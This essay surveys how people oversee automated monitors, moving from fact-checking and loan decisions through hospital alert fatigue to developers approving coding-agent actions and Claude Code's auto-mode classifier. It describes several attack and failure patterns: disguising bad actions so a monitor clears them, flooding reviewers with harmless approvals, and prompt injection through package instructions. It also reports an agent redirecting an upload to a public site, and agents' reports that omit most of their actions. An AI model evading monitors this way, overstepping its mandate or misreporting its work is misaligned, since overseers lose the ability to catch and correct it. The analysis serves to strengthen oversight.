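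An earlier paper, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), also found that accurate AI advice may not improve human judgement. In its experiment, a language model identified 90% of false political headlines, but its fact checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, although fact checks written by humans did.

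### Coarser predictions

If people misuse an exact probability, a designer can give them a simpler signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. Some specialists saw no AI prediction, some saw an exact risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Under their theory, 50% was approximately the best threshold. Specialists shown the 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the exact score.

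Giving experts less information can lead to better decisions. Suppose a specialist should approve every loan with more than a 50% chance of repayment, but gives the AI's score too little weight. They might approve a loan that the AI rates at 90% and deny one it rates at 55%. If the screen shows only "above 50%" for both, the specialist can't tell the weak case from the strong one and is more likely to approve both.

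In the fact-checking experiment, a three-level signal did about as well as the exact probability. This probably differs from the result for loan specialists because the two groups differed in what they could add to the AI's prediction. The loan specialists' own reading of an application contained no useful information beyond the AI's score, so anything that made them follow the score more closely improved their decisions, and full automation would have done better still. Overseers are there partly to catch a monitor's mistakes, and a display that works by making them follow the monitor weakens that check.

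### Showing how the model works, or a few facts about the case

Designers who worry about blind trust often propose showing people how the model reached its prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some saw only its inputs and prediction, while others also saw the weight it gave to each input. When the model had few inputs, seeing the weights made people better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow it more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

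People may not want explanations either. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played loan officers who used an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal a penalty for women or non-white borrowers. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when they would have improved their decisions. What users want is therefore a poor guide to what an interface should show.

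Highlighting shows people selected facts about the case rather than how the model works. The housing simulation by Guo and Spiess, described earlier, adds features one at a time according to how much each contributes. The selected features tend to be surprising, since a reader could have guessed the ordinary ones. With a limit of ten features, choosing them separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same ones for every home.

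A reader can check a highlighted fact against the original record, whereas a language model's summary may contain errors. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for readers who take the highlighted facts at face value. A selection tailored to more sophisticated readers can badly mislead those who take it at face value, and finding the best such selection is computationally intractable in general.

### Showing help only where it should improve the decision

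A designer can also leave the information as it is and choose the cases in which to show it. In September 2026, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, proposed a rule based on this quantity:

value of showing = expected error without the information − expected error with it

If the information can be shown in at most 30% of cases, the best policy ranks all cases by this value and shows the information in the top 30%, except where the value is negative.

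Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without help. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore used data in which some people had judged each case with help and others without it, and trained models to predict the errors people made in each condition. For every possible true answer, they estimated how likely that answer was and how often people would get it wrong. They then multiplied the two estimates and added up the results to estimate the overall chance of error.

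Mistakes in these estimates can make the error rate higher than it would be if the policy showed nothing, but by at most the typical size of the mistakes (their root mean square) multiplied by the square root of the share of cases in which the policy shows information. If the estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points and the policy shows information in a quarter of cases, it can add at most 5 points to the error rate.

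The first tests of the policy used existing human decisions. One dataset contained 1,000 emails that people had sorted into legitimate and fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without a model's prediction and 76% with one. Selective disclosure raised accuracy to 81% with a budget of 30%, but accuracy fell to slightly below the unaided result as the budget grew. The other dataset contained 1,200 noisy images in 16 categories, and the model offered a short list of likely answers. Showing everyone the list raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, while selective disclosure reached 86% with a budget of 90%.

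On the emails, a simpler policy that showed the information when the model was least sure of the answer never did better than showing nothing. The available information can be unhelpful even when a case is hard. A monitor could have the same problem if it sends overseers the cases it is least certain about, along with its own uncertain opinion.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies with 545 participants. Each person classified 20 emails or images and could receive help on at most 6 or 14 of them. In half of the conditions the policy chose when to show the help, and in the others participants asked for it. On the images, participants were right 80% of the time when the policy chose and 77% when they chose, a statistically significant difference. On the emails, they were right 82% of the time when the policy chose and 83% when they chose, which was not a statistically significant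 difference.

The email result may partly reflect how participants treated help they hadn't requested. On emails that the policy selected, participants agreed with the model's label 85% of the time when it appeared automatically, but 96% of the time when they had asked for it. On the images, the gap was two points and not significant. Replacing participants' answers with the model's label whenever the policy displayed it would have raised email accuracy from 82% to 85%.

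Giacchetta and colleagues point to psychological evidence that people value outcomes more when they bring them about themselves, but they didn't test this explanation. A simpler explanation is that people ask for help when they don't know the answer, so they have little reason to reject the model's. Automatic help also reaches people who have already made up their minds. The studies can't separate these explanations, because the people who requested help with an email were a self-selected group.

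### From single cases to overseeing agents

All these judges decided one case at a time, and the experimenters could score each decision. The fact-checkers also learned the right answer after every statement. An overseer may never learn whether an approved action was harmful, and so has less chance to discover when to trust the monitor. Having few known answers also makes it hard to estimate V(x) or the value of showing information.

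Bad cases may also be much rarer in oversight than in the fact-checking experiment. About 65% of the statements the fact-checkers saw were true, whereas only one in a thousand of an AI's actions may be bad. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prevalence effect, in which people miss more of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare. Experiments in which such cases are common may therefore make overseers look more vigilant than they would be in practice.

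The thresholds don't carry over either. Fact-checking accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, while the overseer in the earlier examples loses 50 by approving a bad action and 1 by blocking a good one. With those losses, automatically approving an action is better than automatically blocking it only when the chance that it is bad is below about 2%, so a rule that automatically approved everything rated below 33% would lead to heavy losses.

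A more basic difference is that none of these AI systems was trying to influence the judge. The fact-checking policy is safe to the extent that the AI's confidence is justified. An agent that has learned what a monitor considers harmless could disguise a bad action so that the monitor confidently clears it, and under this policy no person would see it. Highlighting has a similar weakness, because an agent writes much of the information an algorithm might select, such as file names, comments and commit messages. Testing either method for oversight would require agents that try to get bad actions past it.

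The radiologists' mistake seems more likely to carry over to AI oversight. An overseer and a monitor often read the same log, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent observers would be. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind both experiments, suggested training AI tools to focus on information that the person isn't already using. For an overseer who reads an agent's commands, that could mean a monitor that examines the files and network traffic those commands produce.

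## Hospital alerts that staff stop answering

Doctors and nurses have worked with automatic alerts for decades, and researchers have counted their responses to millions of them. Software flags cases and a person decides what to do, as with an AI monitor and its human overseer. Hospital records also cover years of ordinary work, which experiments rarely do. However, most hospital alerts come from fixed rules or fairly simple statistical models, and nobody writes prescriptions to evade them, as an AI agent might disguise an action to evade a monitor.

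### How a drug-safety alert works

When a doctor prescribes electronically, the software compares the chosen drug and dose with the patient's record and with a database of doses, allergies and drug interactions. If the order breaks a rule, a window interrupts the doctor with a warning, for example that the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by confirming the order anyway. Some systems require only a click to override an alert, while others require a password or a reason for the most serious ones.

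A 2006 review of 17 studies, reprinted in van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Figures from a teaching hospital in Birmingham show that clinicians overrode a few types of alert less often than that.

| Subject of the alert | Override rate, less serious alerts | Override rate, more serious alerts |
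|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 53% | 27% |
| Contraindication | 85% | 73% |
| Drug interaction | 93% | 85% |

Doctors in Birmingham overrode the more serious alerts less often, but still overrode most of the serious alerts about drug interactions. In a study of primary care in Boston, seriousness made little difference, and doctors overrode 89% of the highest-level interaction alerts and 85% of the lowest-level ones. At a Boston teaching hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

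In surveys, doctors said they overrode alerts mostly because the alerts were trivial, irrelevant or repeated. In one survey of general practitioners, 22% admitted to overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them.

### Alarms at the bedside

Heart monitors, ventilators and other devices sound alarms when a reading passes a set limit. In April 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned that constant alarms were putting patients at serious risk. According to *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), a database kept by the US Food and Drug Administration listed more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. The Commission's own database listed 80 deaths and 13 serious injuries over a similar period.

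The Commission also estimated that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical response, as the patient-safety organisation ECRI reported in *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013). Many go off because staff have set the limits too tightly or left a device on its default settings.

The death counts are a poor measure of alarm fatigue. ECRI noted that hospitals under-report such events, so the true totals are probably higher. But the Joint Commission also lists alarms that sound alike and unsuitable default settings among the hazards, so fatigue may not explain every death.

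### Too much work, or too many useless alerts

Staff may ignore alerts because they have too much work, or because they have learned that the alerts are rarely useful. In the rational inattention model, either reason would lead them to stop reading alerts. But a hospital would need more staff to fix the first problem and better alerts to fix the second.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues compared the two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

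Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate for reminders, for example 14% instead of 20%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept alerts.

Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed it again 88% of the time, so those who got more repeats would accept fewer reminders overall even if repetition never changed their attitude. This explains only a small part of the drop. Even if clinicians dismissed every repeat at that rate, five more percentage points of repeats would lower overall acceptance by only about 3%. The rest of the drop is consistent with useless reminders making people less willing to consider others.

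Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a proxy for false alarms because they couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand. They treated the number of reminders per visit as a sign of complicated work, since sicker patients trigger more of them. Their results are therefore evidence against the amount of work as the reason staff stop answering, but not against the difficulty of each visit. On balance, the evidence favours the explanation that staff learn to distrust alerts, though no experiment in this group varied the share of false alarms while keeping everything else constant.

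A more recent trial weakly supports the distrust explanation. In *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (2026), doctors invited to enrol a patient in a study saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts the same day. Those who dismissed the invitation were no more likely to have received it outside normal hours than those who answered it.

It is less clear whether people simply get used to an alert over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that response peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder that probably became less relevant as the season went on. But they also cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response to a recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

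### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that updates each hospital patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases. Of the stays the model flagged, 12% involved sepsis.

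Doctors had already recognised many of those cases. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. If clinicians had reviewed every flagged patient once, they would have reviewed 38 for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up. If they had instead re-examined patients each time the score passed 6, they would have had to evaluate 109 to find one who developed sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

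Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which produces more false positives. A higher threshold would have produced fewer, but it would also have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed at the low one. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan, Epic relied on billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise.

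The original model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. EHRIntelligence described another evaluation in which clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher thresholds. Staff have good reason to stop reading alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different statistical method and lets hospitals tune it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. They set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases and compared the two versions on the same patients. Precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the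 old one. Among the cases it caught, the new version crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests.

Those figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the model's catch rate there from 60% to about 42%. The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the tests and treatment that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

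Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts about the same patient for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but didn't make them more accurate. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 between systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different numbers of missed cases and false alarms.

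### Removing and ranking alerts

Hospitals that remove low-value alerts hope staff will pay more attention to the rest. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest test of this idea. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that showed interaction alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave these combinations 12% less often after statistical adjustment. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review that discusses the trial, adds that staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

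However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the trial introduced alerts instead of reducing them, so the reduction alone can't explain the overall 12%. The main outcome also counted only high-risk combinations, so it doesn't show whether combinations that no longer triggered an alert harmed patients.

Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, studied a Japanese university hospital where 55% of the doctors surveyed said they sometimes dismissed alerts unread. The hospital removed two types of alert that had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One appeared whenever a doctor prescribed a drug classed as powerful, and those prescriptions did not increase after its removal. The other warned that the hospital would receive a lower payment for a prescription with seven or more drugs.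 The share of such prescriptions rose by half a percentage point after its removal, so the alert, though widely disliked, had apparently been influencing a few decisions. The hospital observed no harm from the removals, but Takizawa and colleagues did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

A lower override rate alone would not have proved that staff had changed how they responded to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists accept 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they then accept 7 of 50. The override rate falls to 86% even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

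Ranking alerts by seriousness has had mixed results. When van der Sijs and colleagues added each alert's seriousness to its text at a Dutch hospital, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. In another study there, they asked doctors and pharmacists which of 24 frequently overridden alerts the hospital could safely turn off for everyone, and found few.

### Interrupting people or leaving a note

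An alert can also appear as an icon that staff are free to ignore. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared such an icon with a pop-up window in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A model flagged 8% of visits because the patient had a raised risk of attempting suicide. The system then showed the clinician either a pop-up or an icon in the patient's summary panel, chosen at random. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those with the icon.

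Only 22% of the pop-up visits had an assessment in the patient's notes, so clinicians who agreed to an assessment often left no record of having done one. In the icon group, 4% of visits had one, compared with 8% for similar patients in the same clinics a year earlier, which suggests the icon achieved little or nothing. No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts within 30 days, so the trial can't show whether the ignored icons led to harm.

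In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), the share of sinusitis patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% when an alert that had been running silently began to interrupt prescribers. Prescribers took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it. This suggests that a relevant pop-up can change decisions even among staff who see many other alerts.

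But every department can make this case for its own pop-up. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large health system where interrupting alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds each. Making alerts harder to dismiss also has risks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, describes an alert that was nearly impossible to override and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

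### AI that suppresses alerts

Hospitals have begun to use AI to decide which alerts reach staff. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) covers 445 patients with implanted heart recorders. After the hospitals switched on an AI filter, clinicians reviewed 41% fewer alerts, down from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter suppressed 1,007 alerts, or 29% of those that would otherwise have reached clinicians. The rest of the drop came from devices sending fewer alerts in the second period, so the 41% overstates the filter's effect.

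Other systems replace the rules instead of filtering their output. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes Sheba Medical Center in Israel, where a machine-learning system called MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure appears to be a rate per alert, since doctors accepted 43% of MedAware's alerts in an inpatient study cited in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025). If so, the new system led to about a twelfth as many changes in total. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the lost changes would have prevented harm, which can't be determined from the number of alerts.

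The same 2025 study tested another system, MedGuard, which raised alerts on 2.3% of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 57% of the alerts, a far higher rate than in most studies of rule-based alerts. But accepting an alert sometimes meant adding a missing diagnosis to the record rather than making the prescription safer.

A filter trained on clinicians' past responses to alerts may also perpetuate their poor decisions, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) points out. If tired doctors routinely dismissed a useful warning, the filter would learn to hide it from later doctors. Training a monitor on an overseer's past approvals would be equally risky, unless someone had checked a random sample of them.

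### When overriding is the right response

A high override rate may mean that doctors are correctly rejecting bad alerts. In two of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, more than a third of the alerts were false positives. In one of them, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert, for example because the treatment's benefits outweighed its risks. Adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts in three studies. Two of those studies assessed whether the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other.

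*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) reports that reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides of interaction alerts appropriate, a smaller share than earlier reviewers had. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent their colleagues. The practices had also removed many unimportant alerts beforehand, so clinicians saw fewer that were easy to dismiss correctly.

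Even when most overrides are appropriate, doctors may miss many of the alerts that matter. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, intensive care staff override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, staff would accept about 10, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. If all the accepted alerts deserved a response, staff responded to only about 10 of the 24 alerts that deserved one.

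The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are ignoring alerts they should answer. If one alert in ten deserves a response, doctors who override 90% may have accepted exactly the right ones, or they may have chosen at random and missed about nine-tenths of the important ones. The rate also doesn't measure alert fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some hospital staff said poor alerts didn't fatigue them because they didn't rely on those alerts at all.

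*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends that managers also track how many alerts staff receive, how many call for action, how quickly people respond, why they override and what happens to patients afterwards. The reasons doctors enter often help little. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and for 38% the records contained no reason. Reviewers had to examine individual cases to discover that the most common inappropriate overrides involved drug allergies.

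## Developers who approve commands and read logs of coding agents

Developers oversee coding agents, which write and change software, mainly by approving commands before they run and checking the finished work. Researchers plant a dangerous command or a bug and record who notices it, so they can measure missed problems more directly than hospitals can.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

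Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally paused before running a command or changing a file so that the developer could see the proposed action and accept or refuse it. Such approval prompts show developers every action while there is still time to stop it, but they also interrupt developers' other work, up to hundreds of times a day by Anthropic's account.

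Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

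| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the person to allow a command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, or one more for every 175 sessions. All of those sessions contained a planted danger, and most real sessions don't, so the requirement would stop even fewer additional commands in real use.

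The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 6 of 116 (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were evidently hard for both.

This calculation applies to people who answer every prompt. The experiment didn't include a group who saw only a few selected commands and might have read them more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, which would be one drawback of keeping people involved.

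Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but testers who click quickly may also be more likely to get past 50 prompts, in which case the drop overstates how much any one person tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at a random point in the session.

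If fatigue is the cause, an attacker could exploit it by having the agent ask for dozens of harmless approvals before a harmful one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats approval prompts as using up a reviewer's limited attention, and argues that sending too many actions to a person can reduce safety. It recommends limiting how many actions reach the reviewer, partly to resist this kind of flooding.

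The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were more clearly dangerous than many real mistakes.

Evidence from real users also suggests that they read little. They approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone is weak evidence, like a hospital's override rate, because most commands are safe. Their settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. When asked to approve every command, many developers had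 set up their own filters, which let through some of the most dangerous commands.

### Commands or plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan is written in ordinary language and covers many actions, so it takes less effort per action to read. The user also probably has an opinion about it. Someone who wants a small repair will notice a proposal to rewrite the whole program, but may have no view on a particular shell command.

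These figures suggest that developers engage more with plans, but they don't show that developers catch more dangerous actions by reviewing them. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or leaves out a feature. Nobody tested whether developers would reject a dangerous plan planted among the others. Developers who work with plans may also be the ones who already wanted to steer the agent closely.

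Approving a plan also doesn't let developers judge actions the agent improvises later. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but a classifier blocked the attempt. A person who had approved a plan to "upload the report" would have had no chance to object to the new destination. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans with action logs in 2,646 real coding sessions and found that agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps.

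*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes a unit of review between the command and the plan. The user would set out a mandate, which states how they expect the agent to carry out the task, and would then oversee changes to those terms while the agent works. In the upload example, the user would be told that the destination had changed from private to public, but not about the commands that stayed within the mandate. The user would still depend on a filter to detect when the terms had changed.

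### What the classifier receives

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier handles approvals, so developers are not asked about most actions. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, explains how the system sorts actions:

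1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do any that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends the broad rules, such as those that allow any Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them later with version control, software that records every change.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

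The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removed the results because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

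The classifier doesn't receive the agent's messages or the results of its actions, so if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including this information, the classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest of these, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

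So extra information, including the agent's account of itself, also made an automatic reviewer perform worse, though not through fatigue. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. Extra facts about the environment, however, were useful. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more of these facts, such as whether a code repository is public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

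### False alarms, misses and the return to a person

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reconsiders whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

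In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up" proposed changes, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would be a burden if a person had to review every block. If one action in 1,000 is bad, as in the earlier example, only about one block in six would be justified. Auto mode instead sends the refusal back to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent can then usually retry without the developer's attention.

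The person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running unattended in a script, the program stops instead. These limits catch an agent that keeps trying blocked actions, but nobody is asked about a bad action that the classifier allows. They also give a misbehaving agent several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough guide.

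*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a system that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. This design uses human judgement where it might matter most, but it interrupts people far more often than auto mode does. Under auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

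### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions, and the users had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

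Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it doesn't give the rate of harm in all sessions. Suppose six of 10,000 manual sessions and six of 10,000 auto mode sessions involve serious harm, and the safety system flags all twelve. If it flags 95 manual sessions in total and 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also look suspicious, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions involve serious harm, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged.

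Users also chose their own mode, and some save manual approval for dangerous work. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro does the same before the agent sends a code review to a colleague. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval works better.

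Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran or commissioned all of these tests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but notes that it still let through 11% of the planted commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. In a commissioned test, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks turned off, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds.

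Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing, which would look like a normal part of the job. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which reduces the damage from a bad approval, whoever gives it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This recommendation is consistent with its experiment if people read more carefully when they expect danger and have few decisions to make, but the experiment didn't test either condition.

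### How developers check the work

Approval prompts show single actions out of context. A developer who wants the full context can read the agent's log, or the longer trace that many products display, with the agent's commentary mixed in with its actions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they do this. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

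The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never set out to read its reasoning. They had usually broken the job into small tasks that finished quickly. Some also found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again.

Most of their effort went into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards. Review was hard because they hadn't written the code, and each correction could change other parts of it, so they had to read it all again. One developer whose code had to fit into a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others relied on four shortcuts:

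- They read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

Developers save attention by checking something easier than the work itself, but each shortcut fails when what they check differs from the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports mention only about one action in eleven, so a developer who skims the summary misses most of what the agent did. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although both may make the same mistakes.

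Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is too much material to review. Their interviews show which shortcuts developers use, but not how often each one leads them to miss a mistake. The developers were also delegating fairly small jobs in 2025. Agents now work for hours at a time, which makes complete review harder and gives small errors longer to spread.

### Bugs that pass the tests

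Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested the second shortcut directly in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a bug that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, the code passed the tests but had a silent bug that broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

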